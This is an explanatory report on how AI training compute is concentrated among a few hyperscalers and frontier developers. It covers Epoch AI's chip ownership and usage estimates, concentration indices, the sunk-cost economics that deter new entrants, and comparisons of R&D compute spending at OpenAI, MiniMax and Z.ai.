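# The concentration of AI training compute in a few firms, and its effect on smaller developers

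## Training compute and who holds it

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The most capable general models need so much that their developers use hundreds of thousands or millions of specialised chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of the world's supply. The industry calls them hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. The best-supplied users are the frontier developers, which train general models at or near the highest capability of the day. This group overlaps with the hyperscalers and consists of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which SpaceX bought in 2026). Smaller developers rent what capacity they can get, adapt models that others have trained, or choose problems that need less calculation.

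The concentration of AI compute depends on whether one counts the chips a company owns, the chips it uses, or the chips it uses for training. A company can rent its chips to a rival or use chips it does not own. At any moment, only some of the chips it uses are training models, while others are running models to answer users' questions. Outsiders can estimate ownership fairly well and use more roughly, but they have no reliable figure for training alone.

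### Counting the calculation

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, the model predicts the next token in a very large body of general text. The training software measures the error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, then repeats this over trillions of tokens. Post-training shapes the pre-trained model's behaviour and skills through example answers or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever led to high scores. Fine-tuning is post-training that adapts an existing model to a particular task or body of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer users, and it competes with training for the same chips.

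Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. For pre-training they use an approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Calculating how much each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as many, which adds four. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of Meta's Llama 3 405B, therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

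The formula needs adjusting for anything other than pre-training an ordinary dense network. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, so only those count. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes to generating attempts, which requires only the forward pass and therefore about two operations per parameter rather than six.

FLOP measure the work in a training run, but measuring a company's fleet of chips requires a different unit because companies mix chips of several makes and generations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's widely used H100. One of Google's seventh-generation chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion operations a second, so the 16,000 H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3 405B could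 in principle finish 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 13 days. Real runs take several times longer, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data and often work in 16-bit numbers at half the speed. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where calculating speed is usually the limit.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to about five million H100s and mostly in chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. The largest owner outside the five was probably CoreWeave, a neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out AI chips), with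 around 850,000 H100-equivalents. Government laboratories and universities once ran many of the largest computing clusters, but industry has displaced them at the top, and Epoch now groups the US national laboratories with dozens of small neoclouds under "other" owners.

No public register of chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates how many each maker has sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. For Nvidia, Epoch relies on the company's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and on analysts' estimates of each customer's share. It then checks the results against those customers' reported capital spending. Epoch assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves to those two companies.

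Most of the analysts' estimates date from 2024 and early 2025, and Epoch extends them over a year in which Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power as the year before. Epoch has only one research firm's figure for Oracle's 2024 purchases. These gaps affect the split among the hyperscalers more than their combined share, which Nvidia's own statements constrain. For every owner, Epoch generally counts chips from when the chip maker books the sale, weeks or months before they run in a data centre.

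The hyperscalers' budgets point to further fast growth. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the companies' guidance for 2026 as of the end of October: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The total, excluding Oracle, is $720–740 billion, compared with at least $640 billion in the January guidance. Hyperscaler capital spending had already quadrupled since the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026). Only part of this money buys chips. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia equipment made up roughly 30% of Microsoft's and Meta's capital spending in 2024.

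### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so a ranking by ownership would leave them out almost entirely. Google and Meta own very large fleets of chips but give only part of them to their frontier laboratories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates chip use separately from ownership, counting research, training and inference together.

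| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The evidence behind these rows varies considerably in quality. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted that into chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives nearly the same figure, 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure is based on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only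 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could explain the gap, but the estimate remains uncertain.

Epoch AI admits in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that much of its estimate for the laboratories inside Google and Meta is guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 69% were installed and running, and it has said that around half of its machine-learning capacity serves its cloud business. Epoch assumes that DeepMind's models used some 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% overall, which gives DeepMind 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Neither the 35% nor the 57% comes from a disclosure, and DeepMind's overall share could plausibly be between one-third and two-thirds. The evidence is similarly thin on how Meta divides its chips between frontier models and the systems that choose posts and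 advertisements. SpaceXAI is easier to estimate, because most of its chips are in two data centres whose size the company has described. Even so, the documentation gives a median of 635,000, while the announcement gives 615,000.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in operation and the five developers had 38% of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were in operation and the share rises to about half. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) concludes that the share was "probably less than half". That still looks right for the end of 2025, because a longer delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which start from chips that the parent companies had bought.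 Recommender systems at Google and Meta used much of the rest. Other likely users are second-tier language model developers, companies that run open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), and projects in video, biology and robotics.

The balance has probably shifted since then. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's total tripled, and the company planned to roughly triple its spending on compute in 2026. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naïve, if OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% of the world's capacity and quadrupled theirs each year while the total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years.

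### What is not known about training

None of these figures covers training alone. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between inference and research and development, which puts the research half at around 900,000 H100-equivalents. Even that half is not all training in the ordinary sense, since most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs for its released models. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. Epoch AI infers DeepMind's research and development compute, on the order of a million H100-equivalents, from a line in Alphabet's accounts that also covers salaries, legal costs and philanthropy. Epoch AI gives no comparable split for Meta or SpaceXAI. The estimates also do not allow for idle time, so they count rented but unused chips in full.

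One could instead add up the FLOP of individual models, but the formula needs parameter and token counts, which the makers of closed models generally don't disclose. Epoch AI notes that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The five developers probably account for a larger share of large-scale training of general models than of AI compute as a whole, because so much of the rest goes to recommender systems and to running existing models, but no published figure establishes how much larger that share is.

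### One index, several verdicts

Competition authorities usually summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US agencies regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of the AI industry, from models down to minerals, and found that it rises towards the physical inputs. The table compares some of those results with values calculated from shares that Akimitsu, Epoch AI and the market analysts Synergy Research Group have published.

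| What is counted | Index | Shares behind it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold, by supplier | at least 7,400 | one firm at about 86% |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by country | about 4,000 | China 48%, United States 41% |
| AI chips held, by owner | about 1,150–1,500 | Google about 25%, five hyperscalers 71% |
| Cloud revenue, third quarter of 2025 | 1,410 | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% |
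| Use of models through OpenRouter, July 2026 | about 1,150 | largest provider 19% |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | many developers |

The range for chip owners is an inference. Google has about 25% of the stock and Meta about 10%, which leaves 36% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. An even split among those three gives an index near 1,150. If one of them matched Google and the other two split the rest, the index would be about 1,400, and a generous allowance for smaller owners brings it to 1,500. The index therefore falls below the agencies' threshold even though five companies hold 71% of the stock. This is because it squares each company's share, which gives most weight to a single dominant firm, so several large owners of similar size can score low even when their combined share is high.

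Cloud revenue is a poor proxy for AI chip holdings because it includes ordinary storage and databases and excludes the computing a company runs for itself. Cloud revenue has also become slightly less concentrated. The squared market shares in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) add up to 1,410. A year later, Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to the same firm's data in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), which lowers the sum to 1,293.

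Counts of released models make the field look most competitive. The 2025 sample contains 164 "frontier" models, far more than the leading developers could have produced, and each counts once whatever its cost. Chinese organisations released 48% of them, though Chinese companies held about 5% of the world's AI chips at the end of that year. The same releases look highly concentrated when grouped by country. Akimitsu gives a country index of 5,539 for 2026, but that rests on only 23 models released through July. The usage figure has an even narrower base because it comes from OpenRouter, a single service that passes requests on to many companies' models and whose customers may not resemble users in general.

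Akimitsu concludes from these numbers that the debate about competition in AI focuses on the least concentrated layer, and that the real bottlenecks are chip packaging, lithography and refined minerals. The evidence for those bottlenecks is strong, but the reassurance about developers is weaker because it depends on how the market is defined, a problem Akimitsu acknowledges for concentration measures in general. Epoch's estimates for the five frontier developers contribute only about 325 points to an index of use that covers all AI chips in operation. The index rises to about 2,200, well over the agencies' line, if it covers only those five. The second figure overstates concentration because it leaves out every smaller rival. But a start-up that wants to train a general model has to compete with those five developers, and the chips that select videos for Instagram don't make that easier.

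## Why large training budgets deter new entrants

A developer pays for chip time, salaries and data before it can sell any of a model's answers. Most of this spending is a sunk cost, meaning that the developer can't recover it by leaving the market. It could resell its chips, but not the computing time already used for training. Once the model is trained, each answer costs only the computing needed to produce it, so the developer with the most sales has the lowest development cost per sale.

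### How much a model has to sell

The volume of sales that repays a model's development is

break-even tokens = development cost ÷ margin per token

where the margin is the price minus the cost of running the model. Take an illustrative margin of $1.50 per million tokens. A developer that spent $5 billion has to sell about 3,333 trillion tokens, while one that spent $150 million has to sell 100 trillion.

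A developer that spends $5 billion training a model and earns a margin of $1.50 per million tokens has to sell about 3,300 trillion tokens to recover the training cost. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRouter handled a little over 100 trillion tokens in 2025 for all its models together. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry processed about as many in the second quarter alone. The $1.50 margin is generous, since OpenRouter's customers paid on average about $1 per million tokens they sent and $2–4 per million the models generated. Models also go out of date quickly, and if customers move to something better after six months, the developer has to sell about 18 trillion tokens a day.

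### What a lagging model can charge

A newcomer with a smaller training budget has much less to recover, but it also earns a smaller margin if its model is weaker, because a weaker model has to sell for less. Suppose the leader charges $2.50 per million tokens and spends $1 on running its model, for a margin of $1.50. A newcomer's model also costs $1 to run, but customers would pay $1.20 more for the leader's better answers. The newcomer can then charge at most $1.30, which leaves a margin of 30 cents. To recover a training budget of $150 million, the newcomer must sell 500 trillion tokens, instead of the 100 trillion it would need at the leader's margin.

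The leader can make this worse by cutting its price by 30 cents, which eliminates the newcomer's margin but still leaves the leader earning $1.20. The $5 billion the leader has already spent gives it no reason to keep its price high. An investor who expects this price cut may decide not to fund the newcomer.

Customers differ in how much they value quality, which leaves some room for newcomers with weaker models. On OpenRouter in late 2025, users paid an average of $1.40 per million prompt tokens for search-engine optimisation but only 17 cents for translation, where weaker models were good enough. But in undemanding work, a newcomer has to compete with open-weight models, which any company with suitable chips can host. Competition among hosts pushes the price of these models towards the cost of running them. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed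 models with the same benchmark score.

Entering late also reduces what a developer can charge. The lowest price for GPT-4-level performance fell about a thousandfold in two years. A newcomer that needs two years to match today's leader will have to charge the market price for that performance at that time.

### Why a larger market need not hold more firms

Growth in demand may not make entry easier, even though more sales make any given training budget easier to recover. The economist John Sutton explained why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991).

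Sutton began with industries in which technology fixes the cost of entry, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. In a simple model of competition between N equal firms, each earns S/N², where S is customers' total spending. Firms keep entering until that profit only just covers the entry cost F, so

N = √(S/F)

and a market four times as large holds twice as many firms.

In other industries firms can attract customers by spending more on advertising or research. Sutton called these costs endogenous because the firms choose them. A larger market increases the reward for having the better product, so the leaders spend more and their rivals have to match them or fall behind. Suppose that a product of quality u costs an amount proportional to u^β to develop, and that customers buy whatever offers the most quality per dollar. As the market grows, the number of firms approaches the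 solution of

N + 1/N − 2 = β/2

Market size no longer appears in the equation, so further market growth leads to larger budgets instead of more competitors. If β is 2, doubling quality costs four times as much and the market has room for two or three firms. If β is 10, doubling quality costs about a thousand times as much and there is room for six or seven.

Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries across six countries. Large markets could be very fragmented when firms advertised little, but a few leaders kept substantial shares of even the largest markets when firms advertised heavily.

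AI development looks like the second kind of industry. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites estimates that the compute used for frontier models grew 4.1-fold a year over 15 years, and that spending on it grew about threefold a year. Korinek and Vipra point out that rising investment reduces the number of developers a market of a given size can support. This pushes the industry towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They also expect the market to grow, but don't say whether it will grow faster than investment. On Sutton's account, the two are linked because developers spend more when they expect a larger market.

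In the equation, stronger diminishing returns make the cost of quality rise faster, which raises β and lets more firms survive. But β depends on quality as customers value it, which is harder to measure than a benchmark score.

### What else favours the leaders

The developer of a general model can spread the cost of pre-training over many uses, from copy-editing to checking code, and adapting the model to each use costs far less than pre-training it. A company that builds a model for a single field has to recover the whole cost of pre-training from that field, unless it starts from someone else's open-weight model.

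The leading firms also learn from their users, whose requests show where a model fails and provide training material. Korinek and Vipra don't regard this as the main source of improvement. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that such feedback can even help lagging firms, if additional data loses value quickly enough. Data that rivals can't obtain is probably a larger advantage. Google and Meta train on material from their own platforms. In one survey, 79% of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, so a developer starting now has less of the web open to it than earlier developers did.

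Skilled researchers want access to large computing clusters and equally skilled colleagues, so new firms often have to pay them extra to leave the leading firms. Higher pay increases the supply of such researchers only slowly because the expertise takes years to acquire.

Financing costs widen the gap between established companies and start-ups because developers spend money long before they earn any. Suppose one of each spends $5 billion two years before the revenue arrives. If investors require a return of 8% a year from the established company, it has to recover $5.8 billion. If they require 25% from the start-up, it has to recover $7.8 billion. At a margin of $1.50 per million tokens, the start-up would have to sell about 1,300 trillion more tokens to cover the difference.

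Firms with strong balance sheets can also reserve chips more easily. Suppliers of scarce capacity prefer customers who can commit to large purchases years ahead, and a start-up that signs such a contract takes on a debt it may be unable to pay. Korinek and Vipra count computing capacity among the scarce assets that the leading firms secured early. The OECD suggests in *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) that integrated firms with their own infrastructure may cope better than smaller rivals if financing conditions tighten.

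### Tipping and vertical integration

Korinek and Vipra describe tipping as one of two ways in which a competitive market for models could become concentrated. Tipping happened in search and social media, where many firms competed fiercely at a loss until most gave up and the survivors earned monopoly profits. Economies of scale contributed, as did users' reluctance to switch and network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as others join.

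Models have similar economies of scale, and their users are also reluctant to switch. Network effects are much weaker, since one person gains little when another starts using ChatGPT. Korinek and Vipra instead identify an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a laboratory with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. Its lead grows as long as further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly. This matters even if customers can switch freely, because the advantage comes from the laboratory's own use of the model.

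The other route is vertical integration, where one company controls several stages of production. A cloud company that develops its own models could refuse capacity to rivals or charge them more. A company that sells office software can put its own model in front of every user. When Korinek and Vipra were writing, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing competing models. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that integration can also lower prices by removing one company's profit margin from the chain, and that it protects firms that invest in specialised equipment from exploitation by a sole supplier.

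The market did not develop as Korinek and Vipra first expected. The April 2024 draft of their *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* described OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well ahead of everyone else. By November, 16 laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered running costs. In a ranking based on users' blind comparisons, the best model was expected to beat the fourth-placed developer's best only 58% of the time. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

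These facts weaken the prediction that one firm will dominate, but they don't show that entry is easy. GPT-4 was 20 months old by then, so passing it did not put a laboratory at the frontier. Korinek and Vipra regard xAI's rise as evidence that the market is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", but very few people can afford to. If fierce competition among existing firms keeps prices barely above running costs, little is left to repay development, which gives new firms a reason to stay out.

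### Whether extra compute buys too little to matter

All this assumes that a larger budget produces a noticeably better model. Researchers track pre-training by its loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The reducible part falls as compute, C, rises:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−α)

If α, the exponent relating reducible loss to training compute, is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts reducible loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving reducible loss takes about a million times the compute. Other estimates of α are higher. At 0.155, ten times the compute cuts reducible loss by 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

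*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses the 0.155 exponent in a theoretical model of competition between a rich developer, whose training spending grows 3.6-fold every year, and a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as effective. The gap in loss widens at first, then narrows because the rich developer has little reducible loss left to remove while shared progress keeps helping the poor one. By the paper's formula, the gap is widest a little over three years after the small budget was state of the art, or after nine or ten years if the exponent is 0.057.

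However, customers buy a model for the tasks it can do, not for its lower loss, and small differences in accuracy can matter a great deal in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, compared with 12% for a model that gets each step right 90% of the time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found the same pattern in their own modeling, where the rich developer's advantage lasted longer when a task required more steps. They are unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning, where a model is no longer limited to imitating human text, or for direct contests between models.

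Evidence from real models is mixed. The best models available for 50 cents to $1 per million tokens were catching up with the best at any price. But with parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap between small models and the best looked constant or even wider, though the data are inconclusive. Customers with little money may therefore be getting access to models closer to the best, without developers with little money becoming any more able to train them.

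*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends the analysis to the compute spent on running a model. Larger running budgets bring sharply diminishing returns in the length of task a model can complete, as estimated by the evaluation group METR. This measure has no maximum, unlike a benchmark capped at 100%, where gaps in scores must eventually close whatever happens to underlying ability. The comparison holds training equal, so these diminishing returns don't remove the advantage of a larger training budget.

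### Whether better algorithms help small developers equally

*Meek Models* assumes that a better algorithm multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. A few months later, its three authors and several colleagues published evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025), which tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

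Researchers removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding other researchers' estimates for changes they couldn't test brought the total to about 76, far short of an earlier estimate of 22,000.

Researchers trained models of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, using either the transformer, the design behind today's language models, or the older LSTM design. The transformer's advantage increased with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extending the trend to the compute of a notable 2023 model gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Most of this gain comes from the transformer and from a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. Both discoveries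 are public, but a developer with little compute benefits much less from them.

The extrapolation goes far beyond the sizes tested, and the total is sensitive to the slope measured for LSTMs. The analysis also stops in 2023 and excludes reinforcement learning. The finding that gains were small at small scale is more reliable because it is based mainly on direct measurement.

Putting the newer figures into the older formula shows how much the result depends on this assumption. The small developer's hundredfold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year, while the large developer gains 2.1-fold a year. The widest gap in loss then rises from about 24% of the starting reducible loss to about 40%. After ten years the gap is still 28%, compared with 10% under the original assumptions. The small developer still catches up eventually, but much more slowly.

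*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has favoured large scale, and considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise a model's capability only if its developer has enough compute to use them. In that case, even published discoveries might not help small developers at all.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to separate the effects of training compute, release date and developer on scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%, but from 90% to only 95%.

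At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Over the period, progress shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the compute of the best model in the sample grew almost 5,000-fold. That comparison exaggerates the role of scale. It starts from Meta's Llama 2 70B, although the stronger GPT-4 was already available, and ends with GPT-4.5, whose compute is an outside estimate. Compute remained the main factor when models with such estimates were left out. The analysis also excluded ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Including them made frontier progress less dependent on scale, though scale still mattered most.

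Small developers have better prospects below the frontier. The compute needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Yet every major developer used compute more efficiently than the typical small one, by a factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek and about 60 for Microsoft. Efficiency could also differ 40-fold between two models from the same company, so skill and luck matter as well as size. Small models probably get some of their efficiency from large ones. Mertens and colleagues include "teacher models" among the possible sources of a developer's advantage, and the compute used to train a teacher doesn't count towards its student's total.

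### Prices and turnover

Market data are the best evidence that large training budgets have not ended competition. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually kept its position for only a few months. None of the ten most-used models in December 2025 had existed in February of that year. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year. Most usage also went to models well below the frontier, so less capable models still have customers.

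The OECD reports a similar pattern. It lists the cheapest model at each level of quality and counts the developers on that list. The number rose from two to eight over three years, and models typically stayed on the list for only a few months. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, while the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 to 47. However, a developer can make the list with a cheap model of modest quality, so the eight are not all competing at the highest level. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic.

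Customers can also switch models often without switching companies. When Anthropic released a new version of its Sonnet model, most of the customers the new version gained on OpenRouter came from the previous one. A developer that has to replace its product every few months must keep paying for development, and it has less time to recover what it spends on each model. Developers of closed models rarely cut prices after launch, so they still have some protection from rivals. Many customers also stay with one model. On Azure, even firms that used several models typically sent more than 90% of their traffic to one.

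Market entry in 2025 fits the sunk-cost argument better than the total number of new companies suggests. The number of companies with models on OpenRouter almost doubled that year, from 43 to 85, but nearly all the newcomers released open-weight models. The number offering closed models had reached ten by April and was still ten in December. Open-weight models' share of usage rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December, even though they were much cheaper than closed models.

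## What OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent on developing models

OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion in a year on computing for research and development (R&D), which covers training and the experiments behind it. The Chinese developer MiniMax spent roughly $150 million, and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, spent somewhat more than MiniMax. The break-even example compared development budgets of $5 billion and $150 million. At all three companies, the final training runs for released models accounted for less than a quarter of the spending. Published training costs such as DeepSeek's cover only the final run, so they understate what an entrant has to pay.

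### OpenAI's computing bill in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. The estimate starts from documents that OpenAI gave investors that September, which journalists at The Information and The New York Times described. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI had amortised the research figure, spreading the cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years, which makes the actual research spending $2 billion and the R&D total $5 billion. Epoch kept training and research together because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes them.

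Epoch then estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5. Epoch knew more about the cluster that trained it than about the FLOP involved, so it calculated

cost = chips × days × 24 × price per GPU-hour

where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and an outside estimate pointed to 40,000–100,000 H100s. Epoch put the length of the run at 90–165 days and the price at $1.50–3 per GPU-hour. With 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, the run takes about 173 million GPU-hours and costs about $350 million. For other models, such as GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, Epoch estimated the FLOP and converted them into chip time. All the final runs together came to about $480 million, or a tenth of R&D compute.

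Each step is uncertain, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were far off. If all three GPT-4.5 inputs were at the top of their ranges, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the R&D total. The amortisation period matters less. Final runs accounted for 12% of the R&D total if the $1 billion was the whole cost of research compute, and 7% if OpenAI was spreading that cost over four years.

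The investor documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, the technology writer Ed Zitron later reported that OpenAI's audited accounts showed $7.81 billion of R&D expenses for 2024. That total could include $5 billion of computing as well as researchers' pay, but the published figure doesn't separate them.

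### What the rest of the money buys

Some of the other $4.5 billion paid for scaling tests. Before committing to a large run, a developer trains a series of small models for each design it is considering, plots their loss against compute and extends the curve to the size it plans to build. If the test models use 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10% of the final run's compute, one series uses 14.4% of that compute, and comparing six designs takes 86%. Stopping at the smaller sizes would use less compute but be riskier, because some improvements are worth much more at large scale than at small scale. Anthropic has a team for this work, and Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes its aim as reducing uncertainty before the company uses the compute.

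Developers also use chips to generate synthetic data, training material written by a model. A model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens. If the developer keeps only one answer in ten, producing a trillion usable tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a fifth of the compute needed to pre-train a model on the scale of Llama 3 405B.

The remainder goes to basic research, failed runs and models the company decides not to release. Research on new methods is also requiring more compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among the innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

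Looking only at final training runs can give the false impression that frontier models are becoming cheaper to develop. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier language models typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. But OpenAI had to run many experiments to make these methods work, and Epoch thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

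### The Chinese developers' disclosures

MiniMax, which makes language and video models, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM language models, both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In their listing documents, they disclosed their spending on R&D compute, which AI companies rarely do. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released. They matched each spending period to models released one quarter later, since developers pay for a model months before it comes out.

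For the final runs, Denain and Wu converted FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. The article assumes 15–35% for pre-training on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and the same $1.50–3 per GPU-hour as for GPT-4.5. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes 3.4 million GPU-hours and costs about $7 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. The article's main text gives a range of 5–20% for it, but the appendix gives 1–10%. At 5.5%, the middle of the appendix's range, the same number of FLOP costs about four and a half times as much as at 25%.

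The table compares the results for MiniMax and Z.ai with those for OpenAI. The dollar amounts for final runs and other R&D are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

| Developer | Spending period, as reported | R&D compute | Final runs | Other R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–December 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million (9.6%) | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million (22.6%) | $109 million |
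| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million (12.3%) | $189 million |

The periods given for the two Chinese companies' spending are doubtful. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI, which cites pages of the listing documents, puts MiniMax's spending on R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. A twelve-month total that includes those months can't be smaller, so the $141 million figure probably leaves out the last quarter of 2024. For Z.ai, the same breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million of the $216 million total for the previous six months. Either Z.ai's spending rose more than fivefold from one half-year to the next, or the two calculations define compute differently.

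Z.ai's figure also covers only what it paid outside computing services and excludes equipment it owned or leased. Correcting either omission would raise the R&D total and lower the share that went to final runs. For example, if MiniMax spent another $30 million in the last quarter of 2024, its share would fall from 22.6% to about 19%.

The percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments leave chips idle while researchers fix errors or wait for results. For example, if final runs take 10% of spending and achieve 30% utilisation, while everything else achieves 15%, the final runs perform 18% of the FLOP.

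### Whether followers need fewer experiments

OpenAI spent 35 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. Denain and Wu suggest one reason why a follower might need less. A company at the frontier has to test many ideas at scale to find out which work. Its competitors can read its papers, hear rumours, study how its models behave or train their own models on its models' answers, a practice called distillation. Knowing that something is possible also helps them decide where to look. If followers save on experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their budgets.

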